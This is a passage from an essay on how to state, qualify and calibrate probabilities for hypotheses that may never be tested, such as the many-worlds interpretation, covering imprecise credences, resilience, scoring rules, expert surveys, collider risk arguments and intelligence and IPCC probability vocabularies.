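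Someone with a precise credence would never reject both bets, because Bet A is worth taking below 0.6 and Bet B is worth taking above 0.4. But if your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Whether each bet is favorable depends on which credence in that range you use, so it seems permissible to reject A and then B, even though you would give up the certain $5 from taking both.

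Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. But then you should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste, and that limit is as suspiciously precise as a credence of 0.45. Another is for your range to narrow to between 0.6 and 0.8 when you reject Bet A, so that you would accept Bet B. But if choices changed credences in this way, putting on a raincoat could make you more confident of rain.

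You could also adopt a rule against rejecting both bets in sequence. Elga objects that the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not you rejected Bet A, so if you care only about money, that earlier choice can't affect whether rejecting Bet B is rational.

Some philosophers deny the premise. Isaac Levi, who did much to develop imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person could reject both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't shown what he needs to about precise and imprecise credences. It also seems natural to criticize someone's choices as a whole without faulting each one, as when a person keeps switching between two equally good routes and never arrives.

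The most effective reply comes from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, who found a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed. Under this rule, you choose the option with the best worst-case expected value, taking into account how you will choose later. If you reject Bet A, you will also reject Bet B, because its worst case is a loss, and you will end with nothing. If you accept Bet A, you will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. You should therefore accept both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not refute this rule, but he objects that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

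That drawback is similar to the problem with dilation, where you might prefer not to hear your friend's answer. Elga's argument therefore no longer rules out imprecise credences, but it makes them less attractive for decisions. The argument matters less for many-worlds, since nobody could settle the two bets, but a scientist deciding whether to fund two related experiments could face a similar problem.

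### Imprecise credences in cosmology

Imprecise credences may be more useful for blocking arguments that seem to extract information from ignorance. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, applies them to Gott's version of the Doomsday argument. Gott's version starts from a prior proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of humans who will ever live. This prior treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. If you are equally likely to have any birth rank, and yours is r, then:

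P(total is at most x | r) = 1 − r/x

So there is a 95 percent probability that the total number of people ever born will be at most 20 times your birth rank. With 120 billion births so far, that limit is 2.4 trillion people. It seems suspicious that we can get such a prediction from a birth rank and almost no other information.

Benétreau-Dupin replaces Gott's prior with a set of priors proportional to 1/N^γ, for every γ greater than 1. He says that the 95 percent limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the set as a whole makes no prediction. This appears to be a mistake, because the limit for these priors is r × 20^(1/γ), which stays below Gott's 20r and approaches it as γ approaches 1.

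A broader set does give the result Benétreau-Dupin wants. Some members could assign almost equal credence to every total up to a million times your birth rank r, which raises the limit to about 500,000 times r. If others use ever higher cutoffs, the limit has no upper bound. But this set suffers from inertia, because ordinary evidence about asteroids or wars would still leave the limit unbounded unless it ruled out very large totals.

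Benétreau-Dupin also considers Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant, which assumes that all values in the range that allows galaxies are equally probable before we count observers. In the imprecise version, for each value, some members of the committee favor it and others don't. Benétreau-Dupin adopts a very demanding rule, under which one option beats another only if its lowest expected value is above the other's highest. Under this rule, with suitable priors, no measurement of the constant could support the prediction.

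The result depends as much on the rule as on the imprecise credences. Benétreau-Dupin admits that the rule is too coarse for most reasoning, but thinks it reasonable here because no one has a plausible alternative to the multiverse explanation. With less demanding rules, a successful prediction would still count as evidence, but weaker evidence than under Weinberg's single prior.

### Stating a number and its resilience

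Another approach is to keep the single number and separately state its *resilience*, or how little you expect it to change as you learn more. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, describes two urns that each contain 100 balls, each black or white. You have seen two draws from one urn and a million from the other, with each ball put back after it was drawn. Half of the draws from each urn were black, so your credence that the next ball will be black is 0.5 for both.

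Suppose the next ten draws from each urn are all black. If you began by treating every mixture of balls as equally likely, your credence that the next ball is black rises from 0.5 to about 0.86 for the urn with two earlier draws, and stays at about 0.5 for the urn with a million. Someone with precise credences can represent this difference between the urns, but needs more than one number to report it.

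An informal report might be "0.5, but I expect another day's reading to move it by about 0.2 in either direction". You can't expect it to move in a particular direction, because then you should have moved it already. This report keeps an exact number for later calculations. Readers can also check the predicted shift against how far your credence moves after the day's reading.

Resilience can be misleading for hard-to-test hypotheses. Your odds between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics might barely change in response to new data, even though you chose them almost at random. They may change much more in response to a new argument about the Born rule. A useful statement of resilience has to specify what kind of new information it covers.

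### Hill's model of confidence

Resilience in this sense doesn't affect which urn you should bet on, because both have the same expected value. Hill thinks it should matter, and proposes a model in which a person has several nested sets of probabilities. Larger sets represent statements the person holds with more confidence. After two draws from the urn, you might say with low confidence that the probability of black is 0.5, with more confidence that it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and with very high confidence that it is between 0.01 and 0.99. After a million draws, you could say 0.5 with high confidence.

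Hill's central rule is that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before you rely on it. Suppose you know that at least 10 of the 100 balls are black, and you have seen one black ball in two draws. You might pay no more than $1 million for a chance to win $10 million if the next ball is black, relying only on what you know for certain. But if the prize were $1, you might pay 30 cents. Hill sees nothing irrational in this, although a standard Bayesian who cared only about expected winnings would pay the same fraction of the prize both times.

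Hill's model also separates beliefs from attitudes to risk. If an expert reports a probability of 0.25 to 0.75, readers can't tell whether the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range or the expert is just cautious. In the model, the expert supplies the whole series of ranges, and the decision-maker chooses how much confidence the decision requires.

Hill proposes a scale to ensure that people mean the same thing by "high confidence". It uses another urn, which contains 20 balls, each red or blue. Suppose half of the balls drawn so far were red, and you conclude that the probability of red is at least 0.4. You would be more confident of this after 100 draws than after 10. People can therefore express their confidence in any statement by saying how many draws would make them equally confident in this conclusion about the urn.

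The model resembles the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often attaches a level of confidence to a probability. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill proposed that the IPCC use the model. In their example, experts sort probability curves for how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled by plausibility. On the two most plausible curves, the probability of more than 6°C of warming is between 0 and 0.1, so the experts report this range with medium confidence. To report a range with high confidence, they also include three less plausible curves, which may widen it.

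Harris argues in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* that the IPCC couldn't apply this coherently. Most published curves use only part of the evidence, so they don't represent what an expert should believe after considering all of it. If the experts combined them anyway, the resulting ranges would have no clear meaning as probabilities. The experts could start instead from credences based on all the evidence, but scientists have calculated these for very few climate variables. Even if they had more, Harris knows of no principled way to rank them by plausibility when all are consistent with the evidence.

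Harris also objects that Hill's confidence can't simply be the weight of evidence, because you can increase your confidence just by making your statement less precise. This objection seems less serious, since two draws do support "between 0.01 and 0.99" better than "exactly 0.5". But the difficulty of ranking credences is a serious problem for many-worlds, because there are no draws from an urn to show that a credence of 0.3 is more plausible than 0.1.

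### Many-worlds in each form

As before, Alice would give many-worlds a credence of 2/3 if Adlam and Barandes's argument about the Born rule failed, and close to 0 if it succeeded. If her confidence in the argument is 0.5, her credence in many-worlds is 1/3. If that confidence is imprecise, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, her credence ranges from 0.13 to 0.53.

| Representation | What Alice would record |
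|---|---|
| One number | 1/3 |
| Norton's neutral value | I, but only if she thinks that no evidence or argument bears on the question |
| Imprecise credence | 0.13 to 0.53 |
| One number with its resilience | 1/3; settling the Born rule dispute would move it to about 0 or 2/3, and ordinary experiments would not change the odds against Bohmian mechanics |
| Hill's model | 1/3 with low confidence, 0.13 to 0.53 with medium confidence, 0.01 to 0.9 with high confidence |

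Norton's value would suit someone who had just heard of many-worlds, but it doesn't suit Alice, because she has considered arguments on both sides. The limits of 0.01 and 0.9 in the last row are a rough judgment. Harris's objection applies to them because Alice has no principled way to decide which credences belong in the wider set.

If Alice writes only "13 to 53 percent", readers may not know whether her credence is imprecise or whether she has a precise credence of 1/3 and expects it to end up in that range after more thought. Joyce and Elga disagree about whether imprecise credence is rational, but both can accept a prediction about how Alice's opinion will change.

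Someone with an imprecise credence may still be able to settle on a number. In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that, without new evidence, it can be rational to move from an imprecise credence to a precise one, but not the reverse.

The number with its resilience seems the most useful of these reports, provided Alice says what the number depends on. A reader who judges Adlam and Barandes's argument differently can use her figures of 0 and 2/3 to work out their own credence. The reader couldn't tell from the range alone that her credence depended on the Born rule.

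## Whether a percentage can be calibrated when no answer arrives

Readers who see Alice's credence of 1/3 in many-worlds may wonder whether to trust her percentages. We can check a weather forecaster's percentages by comparing many forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can do this for many-worlds, so we would have to test Alice on other questions or look for faults in her reasoning.

### Calibration and the Brier score

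*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and the share of claims given each probability that prove true. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

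The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards people for telling wet days from dry ones. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The person who always says 30 percent scores 0.21. A second well-calibrated forecaster in the same town, who says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, scores 0.09.

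The Brier score gives people a reason to be honest. If your true credence in rain is 0.7, the penalty you should expect depends on what you report:

report 0.7: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

report 0.9: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

When the penalty is the squared difference between report and outcome, a report that differs from your credence by d adds d² to the expected penalty. Some other scoring rules reward exaggeration. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd and colleagues (2007) consider a penalty equal to the absolute difference. Someone with a credence of 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65. The expected penalty is lowest if they report 1.

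But no such rule can be applied until the outcome is known. If Alice reports 1/3 for many-worlds, her penalty would be 0.44 if many-worlds is true and 0.11 if it is false, and nobody can tell her which. Her credence is still some distance from the truth, as Joyce's accuracy argument requires, but she can't learn from a score she never receives. Someone who wanted attention could report 0.9 without ever being penalized.

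### A record on other questions

One substitute for an answer is to trust people who have done well on questions that were answered. Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, gives the example of Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests. When its members give events a probability of 17 percent, about 17 percent of those events happen, and anyone who rounded their figures to 20 percent would be less well calibrated. Many of these events, such as the impeachment of a particular president, can happen only once, so a probability can be useful even if nobody can repeat the event.

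It is less clear that the skill carries over to other subjects. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record gives us no reason to believe the prediction about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but their point applies at least as well to many-worlds. Election forecasters learn from polls and from their own mistakes, but people who assign credences to interpretations of quantum mechanics never find out which of them were wrong.

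A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that someone's very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003. We would need on the order of a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. Someone who gives a Boltzmann brain hypothesis 1 percent when the evidence supports one in a million could therefore have an excellent record on everything else.

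Bad habits in assigning probabilities probably carry over from testable questions to untestable ones more reliably than skill does. If only 60 percent of the claims that someone calls 90 percent likely prove true, that person is probably also overconfident about claims nobody can check. A poor record is therefore a stronger reason to distrust someone's credence in many-worlds than a good record is to trust it.

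### Forecasts of relevant experiments

Alice can also forecast experiments that bear on many-worlds, such as searches for collapse. In an earlier example she had credences of 0.4 in many-worlds, 0.3 in Bohmian mechanics and 0.3 in collapse theories. If she thinks physicists have an even chance of detecting a collapse by 2050 if collapses occur, she should give 0.15 to a detection by then, and this forecast can be scored by 2050.

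The score won't test how Alice divides her credence between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, though. Suppose Ben has credences of 0.1 in many-worlds, 0.6 in Bohmian mechanics and 0.3 in collapse theories, and agrees with Alice about how hard collapses are to detect. He also forecasts 0.15, so they get the same score whatever happens. Yet Ben considers Bohmian mechanics six times as probable as many-worlds, while Alice considers it less probable than many-worlds.

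This method works better for the cosmological multiverse. Sandora's calculations imply that a believer in the multiverse should expect astronomers to find that exploding stars rarely ruin planetary systems. A series of successful forecasts like this would be evidence for both the believer's good judgment and the multiverse.

### Coherence and agreement

We can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing any answers. For example, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability that both are true. Researchers have tried such checks on language models, which can answer thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that models that did well on certain checks, including one based on this rule, tended to have better Brier scores. *Logically Consistent Accurate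 Forecasts* (2026) describes a method for making a model's forecasts more consistent. On 1,587 questions with known answers, the method reduced the inconsistency between the model's probabilities for claims and their negations by almost 90 percent and improved its Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.138.

These gains came on questions the model had useful information about. Consistency probably helps there because a mistaken answer conflicts with better answers to related questions. For many-worlds, there may be no better answers to correct the mistaken one.

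Even so, a coherence check can show that something is wrong. Suppose Alice says she is 80 percent confident that Adlam and Barandes's argument about the Born rule succeeds, that she would give many-worlds no credence if it did, and that her credence in many-worlds is 50 percent. These statements conflict, because the first two limit her credence in many-worlds to 20 percent.

Another proposal is to use a later forecaster's opinion in place of the missing answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that may end at random after any forecast. It pays nearly everyone according to how well they predicted the final forecast, whose author has seen all the earlier ones and so should be better informed. If the final forecast is q, someone who reported r earns an amount based on

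q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

which is highest when r equals q. If everyone else is honest, forecasters can expect to do about as well by being honest as by any other strategy.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) expresses doubt that markets that pay out on their own final prices would work, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. It discusses a market in which traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and got 75 percent of them right. The replications took so long that the organizers paid out on the final prices instead. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their success doesn't show how people would bet if they knew no results were coming.

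In a market on many-worlds, the last trader would know what the other traders thought but not whether the world branches. If the traders were physicists who shared a prejudice against unobservable worlds, they would earn money by predicting each other's prejudice.

### Expert opinion on questions since settled

Some questions that once seemed impossible to test now have answers. In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues argued that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. Niels Bohr disagreed, and the dispute looked purely philosophical until 1964, when John Bell proved that Einstein's view has testable consequences if distant events can't influence each other instantly.

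In one game, two players in separate rooms each toss a fair coin and then answer "yes" or "no". To win, they must give different answers if both coins land heads, and the same answer otherwise. With any plan they agree on beforehand, they win at most 75 percent of the time. They can win about 85 percent of the time if they base their answers on measurements of entangled particles.

John Clauser carried out the first test with Stuart Freedman in 1972, hoping to prove Einstein right. Their results and those of later experiments agreed with quantum mechanics. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, the results rule out any account that is both "realist" (particles have properties whether or not anyone measures them) and "local" (only their immediate surroundings influence them).

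This history is a reason to write down credences even in claims nobody can test yet, since someone may find a way to score them later. But physicists in the 1960s rarely attached percentages to such views, so we can't calculate how well calibrated they were. The tests also did not rule out the main interpretations. Bohmian mechanics allows distant particles to affect each other, and many-worlds avoids Bell's conclusion because his proof assumes that each measurement has only one outcome.

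*guessing again* (2011) quotes an anecdote from someone who asked a group of physicists how likely they thought quantum chromodynamics was to be right. All of them were working on the theory, which is now the accepted theory of the strong nuclear force, but none gave it more than 5 percent. A forecast of 0.05 for something true has a penalty of 0.90, close to the worst possible. The speaker thought the physicists wanted to appear hard-nosed, and saw some of the same attitude in discussions of the multiverse. If so, the credences people announce for such theories may be lower than the ones they act on.

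A more recent example comes from mathematics. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true limit. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Someone who had assigned a credence of 0.9 to the limit being 2 would get a penalty of 0.81.

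*Limits On Matrix Multiplication* (2018) reports that many people once thought 2.5 might be a barrier, until researchers got below it. One reader commented that 2 seemed correct and that there was "no natural reason" for any other value. A reply on the blog said the answer might be some less obvious number, comparable to Euler's constant.

The complexity theorist Ryan Williams has published numerical credences in several open conjectures. In an interview with The Peterman Post, he discusses his 80 percent credence in P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. He originally said about 75 percent, but raised it after another theorist, Scott Aaronson, objected. Williams keeps his confidence low partly because fast new algorithms so often surprise him. He says that proofs that no faster algorithm exists usually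 confirm what everyone expected. The proof that the exponent can't go below 9/4 is an exception.

At least some of the confidence in 2 seems to have come from a feeling that the simplest answer should be right. People who favor many-worlds for its simple laws rely on a similar feeling, so they have some reason to be cautious. But one surprise is weak evidence about calibration. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time still has about a 12 percent chance of getting six or fewer answers right out of ten, and people tend to remember the surprises. A fair test would need a long list of predictions that experts recorded in advance. It would still measure their judgment only on questions that a proof can settle, and no proof can settle the choice between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics.

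### A survey of physicists

In 2025 the journal *Nature* sent a survey to over 15,000 authors of recent work on quantum mechanics and to people at a conference on the subject. It received more than 1,100 replies. Scientific American reports which interpretation they considered best:

| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (quantum states describe only information) | 17% |
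| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational | 4% |

The Copenhagen interpretation grew out of Bohr's and Werner Heisenberg's view that a particle's properties are not fixed until someone measures them. If the options exclude one another, at most one is correct, so at most 36 percent of respondents chose the right one, and only 15 percent did if many-worlds is correct.

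This allows a limited test of calibration without knowing the answer. Suppose every respondent had assigned a credence of 0.8 to their own choice. At least 64 percent would be wrong, whichever interpretation is true, and their average Brier penalty would be at least 0.42. They would have done better to say 0.5, which guarantees a penalty of 0.25.

The respondents were much more modest. Only 24 percent thought their favorite was correct, and the others considered it merely adequate or a useful tool. Since 24 percent is less than 36 percent, the confident respondents could in principle all have chosen the same, correct interpretation, so these totals don't show that any of them were wrong. The disagreement doesn't seem to disappear with experience either, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a diversity of views in every generation.

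The options may also overlap, since 63 percent of Copenhagen supporters said that the quantum state is only information, which sounds like the epistemic view. Another 29 percent said that it represents something real. If we combine the Copenhagen and epistemic groups, up to 53 percent of respondents could be right.

The 15 percent for many-worlds is the share of respondents who chose it as the best interpretation. It can't be read as a probability of 0.15, because the survey didn't ask for people's credence in each interpretation and only about 7 percent of those contacted replied. The result also depends on who counts as an expert. Among respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics, support for Copenhagen fell to 20 percent. Three-quarters of all respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics, which is a reason to reserve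 some credence for an interpretation that isn't on the list. Experiments would help to decide between the viable approaches, according to 58 percent, so most don't regard the question as permanently untestable.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Arguments about hard-to-test hypotheses can produce extreme numbers, such as the presumptuous philosopher's odds of a trillion to one. These numbers assume that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the claim and A means that the argument for its probability is sound, then:

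P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster. The formula gives:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The probability is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10 percent, the same correction would have made almost no difference. An extremely high probability needs to be lowered to account for a possible flaw.

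Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often published arguments fail. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

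The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet's interior. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

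Allowing for error can also change how someone responds to later evidence. Suppose the presumptuous philosopher admits a 1 percent chance that self-indication is the wrong rule, in which case the two theories are equally probable. The philosopher's credence in the theory with fewer observers is then about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in a trillion. If an experiment favors that theory by a billion to one, the posterior odds are about five million to one in its favor, and the philosopher accepts the experimental result.

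### The dispute over particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was about to start running. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that could convert everything it touched into more of the same.

Safety arguments for an earlier collider in New York State had already shown that such arguments could go wrong. One analysis used about 30 steps to put the probability of a strange-matter disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far larger than the estimated risk. Physicists were also reassured that the Earth had survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out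 that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Another safety team calculated, on one set of assumptions, a risk below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 after criticism from Kent, the physicist who also objects to many-worlds.

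The safety case for the LHC was more careful. Its main analysis of black holes combined three arguments. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small is meaningful only if the chance of a mistake in the argument is comparably small.

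Ord and colleagues praised the use of several arguments but thought the case was incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of about 6.5 billion people, the population at the time, the probability of a disaster due to a flawed argument had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified a number that low.

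Eliezer Yudkowsky heard this argument at a conference, with a figure of at least 1 in 1,000 for each of the two chances. In *When (Not to) Use Probabilities*, he accepts that the safety papers might be wrong but objects to the figures. He writes that "numbers should come from numbers" and that invented ones give shaky reasoning an air of authority. He would rather discuss whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety argument might be mistaken. He also thinks the figures falsely suggest that one more paper could settle the matter, when the same doubt would apply to that paper too.

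Ord and colleagues partly answer this last complaint. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. New papers can therefore reduce the doubt, though by less if they rely on the same physics.

Yudkowsky's main objection is harder to answer. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which nobody knows how to estimate. If we change that chance in the earlier example from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the total falls from one in a million back to one in a billion. But critics can use the formula to see which number to dispute. And for the LHC, Ord and colleagues used it mainly to calculate how low the unknown numbers had to be, which doesn't require knowing what they are.

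Yudkowsky admits that his judgments about the LHC are inconsistent. He would worry much more about a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than about the LHC. Yet he doesn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He would rather leave this conflict unresolved than adjust a number to hide it, but he accepts that trying to put numbers on feelings can help people notice such conflicts.

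The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but we can't judge from this whose figure was best. Someone who gave a disaster one chance in a million and someone who gave it one in a billion would both have expected to survive, and if the disaster had happened, nobody would have been left to score them.

### Alexander and the critics

Alexander thinks people should state probabilities even for questions much less tractable than elections. His simplest argument is that "likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two options, while whole percentages give about a hundred. In his view, someone who refuses to use percentages has to say something like "a little likely, but not super likely", which gives listeners less information.

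Some critics object that such numbers are falsely precise. Alexander answers that a probability isn't meant to describe how much a person knows. The same number can reflect very different amounts of evidence, as with the fair coin and the distant star. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask, and resilience is one way to answer. He also cites studies in which the best forecasters' extra digits were informative, so that events they gave a 23 percent chance happened closer to 23 percent of the time than to 20.

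The second part of this answer doesn't extend to many-worlds, because those studies used questions with known answers. Nobody has evidence that a person who says 23 percent for many-worlds knows more than one who says 20. The first part is sound, but Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it 50 percent. That rule can't hold for every claim, as the problem of dividing up the interpretations showed, because it would give 50 percent to each of six rival interpretations.

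Another objection, from the machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani, is that an expert's credence shouldn't be treated as an argument. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020), he imagines answering one expert's estimate of one in two by claiming to be an expert too and announcing 0.00001 percent. A third person, supposedly more expert than either, then says the chance is over a thousand times greater than one in two, which is impossible. Masrani complains that people can defend any number this way and that nobody learns anything from the exchange. He doesn't think the success of the best forecasters changes this, because he attributes that success to their habit of criticizing their own ideas.

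Alexander replies that quoting an expert's probability is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. It lets people know that experts have found some arguments convincing, though it isn't an argument in itself. This is a reasonable use of testimony when experts largely agree. But physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, so someone can find a distinguished physicist to support almost any number.

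Disagreement can remain wide even after long discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records. The 75th percentile estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among the forecasters.

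Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that such numbers let people avoid accountability. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and "a good forecaster said 10 percent" is not an explanation. They don't object to academic forecasting, though, so this argument has little force against a philosopher who states a credence in many-worlds. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* argues the opposite, that numbers increase accountability because they let us track who forecasts well. Tracking this requires answers, which the philosopher will probably never get.

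A stated credence can still commit its author to revising it under certain conditions. Alice has said her credence in many-worlds would rise from 1/3 to about 2/3 if Adlam and Barandes's argument failed. If someone refutes the argument to her satisfaction and she keeps saying 1/3, her critics can ask her why.

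## How people write and read verbal labels and numbers

Alice could avoid defending a percentage by writing only that many-worlds is "unlikely". Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, observes that people may call a theory or hypothesis "doubtful" or "likely" but rarely give it a number. Alice's readers would have to guess what probability she meant by "unlikely", and their guesses would probably differ widely.

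### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a CIA office that wrote intelligence forecasts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility." The historian Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about a 65 percent chance. When he asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, they gave figures from 20 to 80 percent. Collins (2018), in *How likely is “likely”?*, quotes this account from Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, who point out that the two extremes had very different policy implications.

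Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* argues for using a few expressions of odds consistently. It opens with an officer describing the results of a photographic mission. The officer states as fact that there is a new airfield, says that it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that the other side could improve it and that it is "possible that they will". Listeners can tell that the officer is less sure of each statement than of the one before, but they learn little from "possible" except that the officer hasn't ruled it out.

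Some phrases are much vaguer than others. In a survey for the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts and policy officials assigned probabilities to many of them. For "serious possibility", the most frequent answer was 60 percent among analysts and 70 percent among policy officials, but only about half of each group agreed to within ten points. For "unlikely", the most frequent answer in both groups was 20 percent, and about four-fifths agreed to within ten points.

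### Two official scales

US intelligence analysts must now use a fixed seven-step vocabulary for probabilities. It is set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The IPCC, the international climate panel, has a similar seven-step scale, which Teigen presents alongside others.

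| US terms | US range | IPCC term | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
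| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The IPCC's "likelihood" scale expresses the probability of a claim, not the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. Its ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Alice's credence of 1/3 in many-worlds would be "unlikely" on the US scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, where it is a fraction of a percentage point above that range's lower limit.

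Both organizations separate the probability of a claim from confidence in the basis for it. US analysts may say they have "high confidence" in a judgment because of the quality of their sources, the logic of the argument or their understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. ODNI also asks them to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name the developments that would change their minds.

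The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by combining their judgments of how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree (low, medium or high). *Uncertainty* (2022) explains that IPCC authors use the probability scale only when they can make a quantitative judgment from a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts. Under these rules, a panel assessing interpretations of quantum mechanics would probably report low agreement and give no probability.

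Readers don't always understand the difference between probability and confidence. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, repeated revisions of the US guidance have failed to define confidence levels clearly, and senior officials were confused when analysts put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. Readers would probably be confused about many-worlds too, because a physicist who reported "low confidence in many-worlds" could mean that it is probably false, or that nobody has good enough grounds for any opinion about it.

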